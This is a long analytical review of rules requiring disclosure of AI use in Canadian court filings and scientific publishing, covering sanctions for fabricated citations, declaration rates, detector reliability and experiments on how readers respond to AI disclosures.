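Canadian Lawyer's *Arora v. Canadian National Railway* describes another case, in which Amit Arora, a self-represented litigant, filed a motion that cited at least two non-existent cases. Associate Judge Kathleen Ring concluded that generative AI was the only logical explanation. She criticised the missing declaration but considered the failure to verify "of even greater importance", the reverse of Moore's ranking. Arora had to pay the railway $1,000 because it won the motion, so the amount doesn't measure the penalty for failing to declare AI use. Ring also ordered him to declare and verify any AI content in his next set of documents, due in February 2026.

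In March 2026 the court ordered an Indigenous fisheries organisation and its in-house lawyer to pay solicitor-client costs, which are meant to cover much more of an opponent's legal bill than usual. *Federal Court imposes solicitor-client costs over AI-hallucinated case law filing* (Singh, 2026) reports that the court criticised the organisation for relying on invented case law and dismissed its request for more time. The Vancouver Sun's *Federal Court rebukes lawyer for AI 'hallucinations'* (2026), apparently about the same case, mentions four invented precedents.

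### Warning or punishment

These rulings lend some support to the view that the rule works better as a ground for punishment than as a warning. In *Hussein*, *Choi* and *Arora*, the filers declared nothing, and AI use became an issue only after problems were found with their citations. The court did receive a few declarations, but nobody appears to have reported whether opponents checked those documents more closely, so the rule has hardly been tested as a warning.

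Canadian courts and tribunals can punish fake citations without a declaration rule, and some have punished them much more severely. The Alberta Court of Appeal ordered costs of $17,550 in *Reddy v. Saroya* (2026), although Alberta's courts had only urged caution and human checking. In June 2026 the tribunal that disciplines Ontario's lawyers ordered a suspended lawyer to pay $31,150 after he filed AI-drafted documents without checking them. That is the largest such order in Canada so far, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). Costs depend heavily on how much work the other side had to do, so the gap between these sums and $100 doesn't measure how seriously each body took the use of AI.

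The rule adds a breach that is easier to prove. Choi claimed to have made an honest mistake with a citation. Even if Fothergill had believed him, Choi would still have broken the rule, because he had admitted drafting with AI and had not declared it. The advantage is smaller when the court has to infer AI use from the errors, as in *Hill v. Oklahoma*, since people also make errors unaided. Courtready, a Canadian legal research company, searched nearly 2,500 of the Federal Court's own decisions and found 38 that gave a case the wrong reference code. Mach (2026) reports in *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations* that Courtready's co-founder, Tom Macintosh Zheng, regarded these as innocent mistakes and worried that readers would blame AI. An entirely invented case is much stronger evidence of AI use than a wrong code.

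The notice explains that AI can fabricate citations, so it may also have led some people to look up every case and remove the false ones, even if they then broke the rule by filing without a declaration. The rule was meant to encourage this checking, but the number of declarations doesn't measure it.

### The national count

Canadian courts and tribunals flagged fictitious citations in 111 decisions between 1 January 2024 and 10 March 2026, according to *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026). There were seven such decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. Self-represented litigants had filed the citations in 87 of the 111 decisions. In 29 of the 111, the court did not establish whether AI was the source. *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) puts the total at 186 by early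 July 2026.

This rise is weak evidence about the effect of the Federal Court's rule. The count covers dozens of courts and tribunals, and 167 of the 249 that Macintosh Zheng examined had no AI policy. Like Charlotin's database, the count leaves out fake citations that no judge discussed in a published decision. The known cases are also a tiny share of all cases filed, since the Federal Court alone expected about 35,000 new files in 2025.

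Macintosh Zheng, who is building a citation checker and so has a stake in the question, thinks neither disclosure nor certification solves the problem of invented cases. Ontario lawyers must certify that they are satisfied every authority in a factum (a written legal argument) is authentic. Zheng argues that a litigant who does not know that AI invents cases will sign such a statement in good faith.

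### The Immigration and Refugee Board's version

The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada (IRB), which decides refugee claims and whose decisions the Federal Court can review, issued a stricter rule that took effect on 7 September 2026. *Use of artificial intelligence in IRB proceedings* requires a party who uses AI to write or materially change a document to declare it and name a person who has "reviewed and verified" the AI content and the authenticity of any legal authorities. Parties must check authorities against reliable sources such as legal databases, but AI-generated summaries in those databases do not count.

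The Board also prohibits AI from drafting or rewriting a claimant's story, an affidavit or a witness statement, apart from minor help such as spelling correction. Parties must always disclose AI transcription or translation, and a human translator must still sign a declaration for each translated document.

If this rule had applied to the lawyer in *Hussein*, he could not have truthfully made the declaration unless someone had checked the cases. Naming a verifier also gives the Board someone to question when a citation turns out to be false. But only people who use AI must name a verifier, so a party who conceals the use of AI can leave out the verifier too. Ontario requires its certificate in every factum, so lawyers there must vouch for the authorities whether or not they admit to using AI.

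## Disclosure rules at scientific journals and conferences

In 2023, the year of *Mata*, scientific journals began asking authors to declare their use of AI. Researchers have since counted the declarations in many thousands of papers, and some have also used AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. The evidence on how often people declare AI use is therefore much better for journals than for courts, but there is little evidence on what readers do with the declarations.

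### What journals and conferences ask

In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics issued guidelines that exclude AI from authorship and require researchers to declare its use (He and Bu, 2025, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*). Many journals now have the same rules. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* found that, of 100 neurology journals, 97 barred AI tools as authors, 96 required authors to disclose AI use, and 93 allowed AI-assisted writing.

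Disclosure rules differ in what authors must report. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* requires a statement of "which elements of the work were generated by AI", and authors must declare even language editing. The policy in *AI and authorship* calls for disclosure of the tool, its version and provider, the dates of use and the tasks. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025) require abstracts submitted to its meetings to end with a disclosure sentence if AI produced new text or other material.

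Journals usually hold authors responsible for the content as well. The JAMA Network, which publishes *JAMA* and its sister journals, revised its guidance in August 2026. Authors are responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit, "whether AI generated or assisted or produced solely by humans", according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). AACR makes all authors responsible for verifying every statement "regardless of how the abstract was written". Like Florida's rule for court filings, these duties apply whatever tool the author used.

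Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) examined 65 leading conferences and found that 35 had disclosure policies. Of these, 21 relied on the Association for Computing Machinery's policy, under which AI-created content "must be fully disclosed in the Work". None of the four major computing societies specified what details a disclosure should contain.

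Authors may also struggle to tell what they have to declare. In the opinion paper *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, Matsubara (2026) points out that many journals require disclosure when AI helps to "revise" or "edit" a text but not when it checks grammar. By contrast, the editors of the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* (*JCI*) ended the explanation of their policy, *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026), by disclosing that one of them had used Google searches, "which provide AI overviews". By that standard, almost every new paper would count as using AI.

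### How often authors declare

The largest study, by He and Bu, appeared in *PNAS* in 2026. In January 2025 they collected the policies of 5,114 leading journals. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI, 2 allowed it without requiring disclosure and 1,529 had no identifiable policy. They then used word patterns to estimate how much AI-written text appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers. The estimate rose about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one.

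That finding is weaker evidence against disclosure rules than the study's title suggests. Among the journals that required disclosure, 96.8% allowed AI for writing and editing, so authors who disclosed using it that way were following the journals' policies. He and Bu also did not know when each journal adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers.

One study found 76 declarations of AI writing assistance in 75,172 full texts published since 2023, or about one per thousand. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025, but the study's estimate of AI-written content was then about 40 times as high. Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy. About 70% of all the journals had one, so there is little sign that the policies increased disclosure.

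In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, Cokyasar (2026) found a higher disclosure rate in engineering. Cokyasar measured the full text of 12,866 articles, most drawn at random, and read every stored document that a search flagged as containing a declaration of AI use. There were no declarations before 2023 and one in 2023. The rate reached 1.1% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025.

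In April 2024, the medical publisher BMJ Group began requiring authors to answer a question about AI use when they submit a manuscript. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, reports that authors disclosed using AI for 1,431 of the next 25,114 research manuscripts (5.7%). Most of them (87%) had used it to improve their writing. The JAMA Network has asked a similar question since August 2023. Authors declared AI use for 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts, according to a MedPage Today report reposted by Awesome Capital as *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026). The rate rose from 1.7% to 6.0% over about two years.

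The highest disclosure rates come from two AI conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosures of AI use in 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference, and in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

| Where authors declared | Period | Papers | Share with a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers, leading journals in all fields | Since 2023 | 75,172 | 0.1% |
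| Published articles, engineering journals | 2025 | Part of a sample of 12,866 | 3.7% |
| Submission form, 13 JAMA Network journals | August 2023 to October 2025 | More than 105,000 | 3.3% |
| Submission form, 49 BMJ Group journals | April to November 2024 | 25,114 | 5.7% |
| Accepted papers and their checklists, EMNLP | 2025 | 3,216 | 40% |
| Submitted papers, ICLR | 2026 | 19,525 | 64% |

### Why the rates differ so much

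Two studies of *JAMA Network Open* allow a comparison between AI use declared on submission forms and AI use declared in published articles. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues report that authors declared AI use for 4.1% of manuscripts submitted from September 2023 to May 2025. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) found declarations in only 15 of the 7,251 articles (0.2%) that the journal published from January 2022 to March 2025. The second study's period begins before ChatGPT, which lowers the rate, but even if all 15 articles had appeared in the last 19 months, the rate for those months would be only about 0.4%, assuming steady output.

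Some of the remaining gap arises because the studies counted different things. The form covers all uses of AI, whereas Wolfrath and colleagues searched for the names of language models and counted only help with drafting or editing. Manuscripts with a declaration are also less likely to be published, as discussed below. Whatever the causes, the journal's readers see far fewer declarations than its editors do.

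Where the author has to put the statement also matters. The publisher Elsevier asks for a separate declaration in the manuscript, and its journals accounted for 79 of the 98 articles in which Cokyasar found a statement. In 2025, 7.0% of the sampled Elsevier articles had one, compared with 2.2% at MDPI, 1.4% at Wiley and none at the American Chemical Society. Cokyasar thinks this difference between publishers also explains He and Bu's much lower rate, because they could download mostly open-access versions, while the engineering sample included subscription articles, many from Elsevier. He and Bu also reported only statements in the methods and acknowledgment sections, so they may have missed some under a separate heading.

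A compulsory question should produce more declarations than a request for a statement, because an author who wants to hide AI use has to give a false answer instead of just omitting the statement. BMJ Group's declaration rate of 5.7% is indeed well above the rates in most published papers, but it is far below the 50% to 76% of researchers who said in surveys that they used AI in their work. AlFayyad and colleagues cite this gap as a sign of underreporting. The surveys exaggerate the gap, since a researcher may use AI for work that never reaches a manuscript.

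The person who fills in the form may not know whether the other authors used AI. The BMJ manuscripts had almost nine authors on average, and the odds of a declaration fell by about 1% with each additional author, although a larger team would seem more likely to include somebody who used AI.

Some authors deliberately hide their use of AI. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 *Nature* survey that asked researchers whether they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Among mid-career researchers, 17% said yes and another 47% said they had not but would be willing to. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) stressed embarrassment as a motive, but He and Bu offered that only as one possible explanation and did not measure motives.

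AI researchers are probably less embarrassed about using AI, and ICLR encouraged them to include a separate section on it. The disclosures are common but often uninformative. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions, and shared authors did not explain the overlap. A detector classified the statement as AI-generated. In it, the authors say that a language model only polished the writing and that they take full responsibility. That may be true of all 95 papers, but authors who copied the statement may not have thought about taking responsibility.

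Most disclosures did not include an acceptance of responsibility for the paper. Only 2% of those at EMNLP and 23% of those at ICLR did, although 71% of the 109 computer scientists Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed expected one. Authors can be responsible under a venue's rules even if their disclosure does not say so, which makes the omission less important.

### How reliable the detectors are

Declaration rates alone do not show how many authors use AI without declaring it, so several researchers have used detectors. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale analysed text submitted to AACR's ten journals from 2021 to 2024. In 2024 their detector flagged 2,749 of 11,959 abstracts (23%) and 10% of methods sections.

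Of 18,467 abstracts submitted between the start of 2021 and September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the detector wrongly flagged 40, or 0.22%. At that rate, about 26 of the 2,749 abstracts it flagged in 2024, or 1%, would be false alarms. Detectors have a reputation for misjudging people who write English as a second language, and authors outside English-speaking countries were more than twice as likely to be flagged. But the small number of false alarms before ChatGPT suggests that this bias explains little of the difference.

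Other detectors and settings produce more errors. Wolfrath and colleagues used the commercial detector Originality.AI to find articles in which AI had written more than 10% of the text. It flagged 195 of their 7,251 articles (2.7%). It had flagged between 0% and 2.2% of articles in the months before ChatGPT became popular, and most of those were probably false alarms, so a large share of the 195 may be mistaken. The March 2025 figure is more reliable, because the detector flagged 11.3% of that month's articles and even an error rate of 2.2% would account for only about a fifth of them. Richard She, a biologist in Singapore, found a similar level with a different detector, Pangram, which classified at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of 2025 papers in 13 biomedical journals.

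It is harder to know how much AI text the detectors miss. Of the 15 *JAMA Network Open* articles whose authors declared AI help with the writing, Originality.AI flagged only six. It may have missed the other nine, or their authors may have used AI too lightly to reach the 10% threshold.

Even when a detector correctly flags AI use, that doesn't prove the author broke a disclosure rule. Evanko and Di Natale's detector could not distinguish text written by AI from text translated or edited by AI. The Royal Society requires authors to declare the use of AI for language editing, but other journals exempt help with grammar, so the same flagged paragraph might need a declaration at one journal and not at another.

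### What silence tells an editor

An editor who receives a manuscript with no declaration may want to know how likely it is that AI wrote part of the abstract. The cancer journals' 2024 figures give a starting estimate of 23 in 100. Evanko and Di Natale do not report how many authors declared AI use, so the calculation below uses BMJ Group's rate for the same year, rounded to 6 in 100. That leaves 94 in 100 manuscripts without a declaration.

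The detector probably flagged between 18% and 24% of the 94 manuscripts without a declaration. The number is 17 (18%) if it also flagged all six manuscripts with a declaration, and 23 (24%) if it flagged none of those six. In *JAMA Network Open*, the detector flagged 40% of the articles with a declaration, and the same proportion here would give about 22%.

Learning that the author declared nothing therefore lowers the editor's estimate only from 23% to about 22%. It would fall to 5% only if 19 of the 23 authors with flagged abstracts declared. The result does not depend much on the figure borrowed from another publisher. Among the articles Wolfrath and colleagues studied, the detector flagged 2.7% of all articles and 2.6% of those without a declaration.

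These estimates would all be higher if the detector missed some AI-assisted abstracts. If it missed one in three, the starting figure would be about 34%, and the range for manuscripts that disclosed no AI use would be roughly 30% to 37%. Counting AI use in other parts of the manuscript would raise the estimates further.

A declaration is good evidence that the author used AI, since few people would falsely admit to it. But an editor who checks only manuscripts with a declaration will examine the work of more candid authors and miss most AI-assisted manuscripts. This may be worse than choosing manuscripts at random if candid authors are also more careful.

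The *JCI* now requires an explicit AI disclosure statement in every published paper, according to Jackson and colleagues. Authors who used no AI presumably have to say so. An author who conceals AI use must then publish a false statement, which the journal can cite as misconduct if the use is discovered. BMJ Group's experience suggests that many authors would still conceal it.

### What editors do with a declaration

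The *JCI* editors write that there should be no "penalty" for using AI and that they want to understand how authors use it. At the Royal Society's journals, editors and reviewers judge whether the AI use was appropriate. The journals may also ask for the author's prompts and the tool's output, and may reject a manuscript if the author can't provide them. This is one of the few rules under which a disclosure could lead directly to a check, although prompts show how a text was produced, not whether it is correct. Matsubara complains that journals generally do not say how they evaluate a disclosure, so authors may reasonably fear that it will count against them.

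Some evidence suggests that manuscripts declaring AI use fare worse. At the JAMA Network, declarations were more common among manuscripts that editors rejected before review, or that authors withdrew, than among those that were accepted or sent back for revision, according to Awesome Capital. Editors may have penalized authors for disclosing AI use, as readers have done in some experiments. But the cancer journals also rejected manuscripts with detected AI text more often, and their editors probably did not have the detector's scores when they decided. Weaker manuscripts may contain more AI text, in which case declarations would be correlated with rejection even if no editor read them. A journal could test whether declarations affect decisions by hiding them from editors for a random half of manuscripts and comparing the outcomes.

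None of these studies recorded whether an editor or reviewer checked a manuscript more closely because of a declaration. Roy Perlis, who edits one of the JAMA Network's publications, defends disclosure for its effect on authors instead. He argues that it ensures they "at least momentarily consider" that they are responsible for the whole article. But journals ask about AI use when the author is submitting a finished manuscript, and a moment's thought at that stage is unlikely to make many authors recheck 50 references.

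The cancer journals banned reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023, which had a visible but brief effect. The number of reviewer comments flagged by the detector fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of the year and then began rising again. Evanko and Di Natale describe the drop as more than 50%, but a fall from 46 to 34 is about a quarter.

### Fabricated references

Fabricated citations are a good test of these rules because outsiders can check them without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote the paper. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (sites where researchers post papers before peer review) and the archive PubMed Central. By a conservative estimate, papers from 2025 contained 146,932 references to works that do not exist. These references were especially common in manuscripts whose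 wording suggested AI assistance. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

When authors do declare AI use, their declarations rarely point to problems with citations. Only 49 of the 1,431 BMJ authors who declared AI use mentioned using it to search the literature, and eight mentioned using it to manage references. If an author declares that AI polished the prose, a reviewer has little reason to look up the citations.

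Disclosure rules that researchers find more sensible might be worse at catching invented references. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked computer scientists to rate how necessary it was to disclose AI help with 21 tasks. Generating synthetic data ranked highest, while finding relevant literature and formatting references were among the bottom five. Mohapatra and Pruthi therefore suggest making disclosure optional for those two tasks. That is reasonable if disclosure is meant to show how much intellectual work the authors did themselves. But requests for citations raised fabrication rates in Naboulsi's tests, so a rule meant to catch invented references would treat these tasks as among the most important to disclose.

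The Royal Society's policy shows how a disclosure rule can penalise the wrong thing. Under the policy, a journal may retract an article if AI use comes to light after publication. Read literally, this covers an accurate paper whose authors used a chatbot to correct their English and forgot to say so. The policy also warns that AI can invent references and makes authors responsible for them, but it sets no specific penalty for including them. Moore similarly treated the failure to declare AI use as the real issue in her costs order in the Canadian case of *Hussein*.

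A penalty for the invented reference itself would be easier to apply fairly. The editor would only need to show that the cited work does not exist, and the authors would gain nothing by concealing AI use. Yin's audit shows that a computer can search for such references on a very large scale, which is not possible for undeclared AI use. A person should still confirm each case before an editor punishes anyone, because a database may lack a real but obscure work, and authors also misprint titles without using AI.

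Some editors already go further than their rules require. According to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026), the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to scholars who had been falsely cited, including Sarah Richardson. Judge Castel required something similar of the lawyers in *Mata*.

In October 2026, the preprint server arXiv instead tried to limit the volume of papers by capping the number that one person can submit. Jones (2026) discusses the decision in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* The cap applies whether or not anyone used or declared AI, so it gives authors no reason to hide their use of AI. However, it does not distinguish careful papers from careless ones, and someone can submit a paper full of invented references without exceeding it.

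### Warranting the argument instead of listing the tools

Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, argues that disclosure does not show what matters, which is whether the author can stand behind the resulting claims. A statement such as "I used model X to suggest citations" only describes an activity. Mirończuk uses the term "authorial warrant" for the capacity to understand, justify and defend the specific claims within one's contribution. A practical test is whether the author can reconstruct the reasoning without offering the model's output as sufficient justification.

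Mirończuk's argument depends on a distinction between routine and cognitive delegation. Suppose two authors each ask a model for 40 papers on a subject. One assesses every paper independently and adds others from a proper literature search, so the model has done a routine task, much like formatting. The other relies on the model's list to decide which evidence counts, which is cognitive delegation because the output has shaped the paper's argument. Mirończuk allows cognitive delegation if the author evaluates the result appropriately for the task, for example by checking the sources or testing the code. Both authors could truthfully make the same disclosure, as could the careful and the careless filer in Diner's Canadian example.

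Warrant comes closer than disclosure to what readers want from an author, but editors would find it difficult to enforce. Mirończuk treats warrant as something researchers acquire through training and supervision, and does not propose a new form to sign. An editor cannot tell from a manuscript whether its authors understand it. Reviewers can ask why the authors chose a method, but a model can write the reply. Interviewing authors would be a better test, but few journals could do so for every paper.

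Mirończuk also accepts that no one person can answer for the whole of a large collaborative paper, so each contributor needs warrant only for the claims in their own part. This is realistic about modern science, but an invented reference may be in a passage that nobody regards as theirs, which leaves no one accountable for it. AACR avoids this gap by making all authors fully responsible for the whole abstract, although this requires more knowledge than some of them will have.

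Mirończuk still wants authors to document a model's use as part of the method if it materially generates or changes analytic code, produces synthetic data or alters a research procedure. A reader who wants to repeat the work may need to know which model produced the data and when, since the same prompt can give different results on a later version. This is probably the strongest reason to keep disclosure rules, but current declarations rarely help readers repeat the work. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper, 16.1% writing or editing code and 2.1% generating synthetic data.

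Disclosure can also protect authors. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that a statement made in advance is useful evidence if a detector later wrongly flags the author for breaking the rules. But disclosure can disadvantage people who use AI to translate or correct their English, since reviewers may infer that they are not native speakers and judge them less favorably. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding such declarations from reviewers until the review is over.

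The *JCI* editors give another reason for disclosure, which is to learn how researchers use AI. Declarations are informative about the researchers who make them, but they are a poor basis for measuring AI's effect on science. On the cancer journals' figures, about 22% of papers without declarations are also AI-assisted, so comparing papers with and without declarations would make any real difference in quality look smaller than it is. If candid authors are more careful than others, the comparison could even make AI-assisted papers look better than they are. An anonymous survey after publication, with no editor reading the answers, would probably give a more accurate picture.

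## Experiments on how readers treat disclosed AI use

Journals have collected thousands of AI declarations without recording how readers respond to them. Experimenters can measure this directly by showing people the same work and telling them different things about how AI was used in it.

A reader who learns that AI was involved may trust the author less, rely less on the text, or check it more. These reactions have different effects on errors. If a brief has 20 citations and two are invented, a judge who only trusts the lawyer less will be more doubtful about all 20, including the 18 real ones, while a judge who looks up the cases will find the two that don't exist, whether or not they trust the lawyer. Most of the experiments measure trust, and very few count the errors that readers find.

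### Trust in the author

The largest body of evidence comes from Schilke and Reimann (2025) at the University of Arizona. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants consistently had less trust in people who disclosed using AI. Trust fell by 16% for a professor who used AI in grading, 18% for companies that used it in advertisements and 20% for designers, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Glessmer (2025) explains on an academic blog that the grading experiment had two comparison groups, one told that a teaching assistant had helped with the grading and one told nothing about help. Students trusted the professor least when the help came from AI, so they were not simply objecting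 to the professor having help.

Disclosure reduced trust even when it said that AI had only proofread the text, or that a person had reviewed the AI's output. A certification of review that mentions AI may therefore reduce trust in its signer as much as a disclosure of AI use alone. An accuracy certificate avoids this problem because it need not mention AI.

Schilke and Reimann's later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, gives a clearer idea of the size of the effect. In one experiment, 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in him was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it. Relative to the spread of individual ratings, the difference is 0.46 standard deviations (*d* = 0.46). With an effect of that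 size, about a third of the people who saw the disclosure would still trust the director more than the average person who did not. People may also find AI especially offensive in a dismissal letter.

How readers react to disclosed AI use seems to depend on the task. Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, collected 990 evaluations from 261 participants and found that disclosure hurt readers' perceptions most in social and personal writing. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes similar research in which people judged AI users harshly over personal messages, even when the users were honest about it, but much less harshly over technical work such as coding. Legal briefs and research papers are probably closer to technical work, although readers also expect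 the argument to be the author's own.

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments, with 4,439 participants, on what people think of colleagues who use AI, whether or not those colleagues disclose it. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the tasks. In one experiment, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, from a colleague or from nobody. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the others. In another, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers, and their own pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. In the last experiment, the penalty disappeared when the job was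 digital and clearly suited to AI.

### Where AI is ordinary

Experience with AI may also explain why two experiments on computer code disagree. In both, engineers reviewed identical code and rated its author. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated the author 9% less competent if they believed AI had helped, with a larger penalty for women and older workers. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) found no penalty among 447 engineers at Microsoft. Their paper also breaks down the 2025 result by whether the reviewers had adopted AI themselves.

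| Who judged | What they judged | Loss from disclosed AI use (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 94 people recruited online (Schilke and Reimann) | Trust in a manager who wrote a dismissal letter | 0.46 |
| Engineers at the Chinese company (Acar and colleagues) | Competence of the code's author | 0.31 |
| Those of them who had not adopted AI | The same | 0.46 |
| Those who had adopted it | The same | 0.02 |
| 447 Microsoft engineers (Butler and colleagues) | Competence of the code's author | 0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

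Only 41% of people at the Chinese company had adopted AI, whereas 97.8% of the Microsoft engineers used it to write code. The Microsoft experiment was easily large enough to detect a penalty as big as the one at the Chinese company. Labels did influence its participants, who rated the same code and its author more highly when the author had a senior title. But the AI disclosure was a single sentence in the note accompanying the code, and some engineers may have overlooked it.

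Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosure reduces trust because it makes the author's way of working seem unusual, which leads people to doubt the author's commitment and sincerity. If so, the loss of trust should shrink as AI use becomes normal. In their earlier experiments, however, a favourable view of technology reduced the loss without eliminating it. Liking technology is not the same as using AI every day, though, and many of those experiments took place when fewer people used it that often.

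### When someone else reveals it

Schilke and Reimann also tested what happens when someone else exposes an author's use of AI, for example with an AI detector. Trust fell furthest in this case. An author who is certain to be found out is therefore better off disclosing the use of AI, even though disclosure also lowers trust.

When undisclosed AI use is exposed, readers object both to the use and to the concealment. In *Mata*, Judge Castel faulted the lawyers for the concealment but not for using AI in itself. A disclosure rule strengthens the objection to concealment, because staying silent then breaks a rule as well as disappointing the reader.

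### Belief in the text

Evidence is mixed on whether disclosing AI use makes a text less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of experiments, describes one in which people rated the source of some advice as less competent after learning that AI had written it, but their intention to use or share the advice did not change. The review also cites experiments in which an AI label made arguments less persuasive.

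*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports one of the clearest tests, in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The message carried a label naming an expert AI model, a label naming a human policy expert, or no label. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it. The labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it. This shows that people can notice and believe a disclosure without changing how they respond to the message. It doesn't show that they were careless, since a reader who finds an argument sound has no reason to reject it because of who wrote it.

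Other results vary with the material. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a representative sample of British adults and found that a label made an article seem less accurate but had limited other effects. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for disclosed AI use among 254 readers of very short stories. A label that makes a text seem less accurate may lead readers to doubt true statements as much as false ones.

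Research papers are closer to the work that disclosure rules cover. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed abstracts to 69 readers with expertise in machine learning. Each abstract came in three versions: the authors' original, a language model's edit of it, and one the model wrote from the full paper. Some readers were told which version they had, while the others had to guess. Those who guessed were right in 35 of 98 cases (36%), hardly better than the one in three expected by chance.

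Readers then rated their trust on a scale from −2 to +2.

| Version of the abstract | Average trust when told | Average trust when guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Edited by AI | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Written by people | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Written entirely by AI | 0.54 | 0.51 |

These figures seem to contradict Schilke and Reimann, since being told about AI editing went with higher trust, but the two studies made different comparisons. Akpinar and colleagues asked the guessing group how likely it was that AI had been involved, which probably made those readers suspicious of every abstract. They rated AI involvement as fairly likely even for the abstracts that people had written. The experiment therefore suggests that readers who already suspect AI may prefer to be told, though with only 69 participants this is tentative. It doesn't show that adding a declaration to an ordinary paper would raise trust, because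 a journal reader who sees no declaration may not think about AI at all.

In their written comments, readers who had to guess who had written the abstract looked for signs of AI, such as odd phrasing, while those who knew paid more attention to missing numbers and unsupported conclusions. That is a better way to read, but they were still judging how the abstract looked, without checking it against the paper's data.

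### Do readers check more?

The closest evidence comes mostly from code review, in which engineers inspect a colleague's changes before accepting them. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but the researchers marked some passages as AI-generated for some participants and left the same passages unmarked for others. The mark included the prompt that supposedly produced the code.

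Reviewers spent longer on code marked as AI-generated. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on a complex 25-line passage, about five seconds (33%) longer on a six-line passage, and hardly any longer on the simplest passages. Many reviewers said they had been more thorough with marked code, but they did not read it in finer detail. Their eyes jumped about as far from one point to the next as they did in unmarked code.

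Reviewers may have spent some of the extra time on the prompt. Fourteen of the 32 used it, either to understand the code or to test whether the code did what the prompt asked. The same notice can evidently make some readers more attentive and others less. A test manager who trusted AI more than people reported paying less attention to the marked code, because they believed humans make more logical errors.

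The researchers planted faults in the files to make the task realistic, but they did not measure how many the reviewers found. They cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults, which makes it plausible that the extra seconds helped. But good reviewers may both look longer and find more, so extra time caused by a label might not have the same benefit.

Butler and colleagues planted eight bugs across three of their four pieces of code. They found that reviewers did not write more comments when the author disclosed AI use, but did not report how many of the bugs the reviewers caught. The number of comments is a rough measure, since a reviewer can write three remarks about style and miss a serious fault.

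An experiment by Tang and colleagues (2024), which Khojah and colleagues cite, comes closer to measuring errors. It asked 28 people to check and repair code written by GitHub's AI assistant Copilot, and only some of them were told where the code came from. Those who knew searched more and did better at the task, but had a heavier mental workload. This is the best evidence that knowing about AI use can improve checking, but the group was small and everyone in it already had instructions to look for faults. A busy judge has no such instructions, so a label would first have to prompt the judge to start looking.

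No published experiment appears to have given lawyers, editors or peer reviewers the same document with and without an AI notice and counted how many planted false citations they found. Experiments in which people trust a disclosing author less do not show whether those people would find more of the false citations. Among the Microsoft engineers, disclosure led to no penalty and no additional comments. If readers check because they are suspicious, they may stop reacting to disclosure at the same time as authors become comfortable with it.

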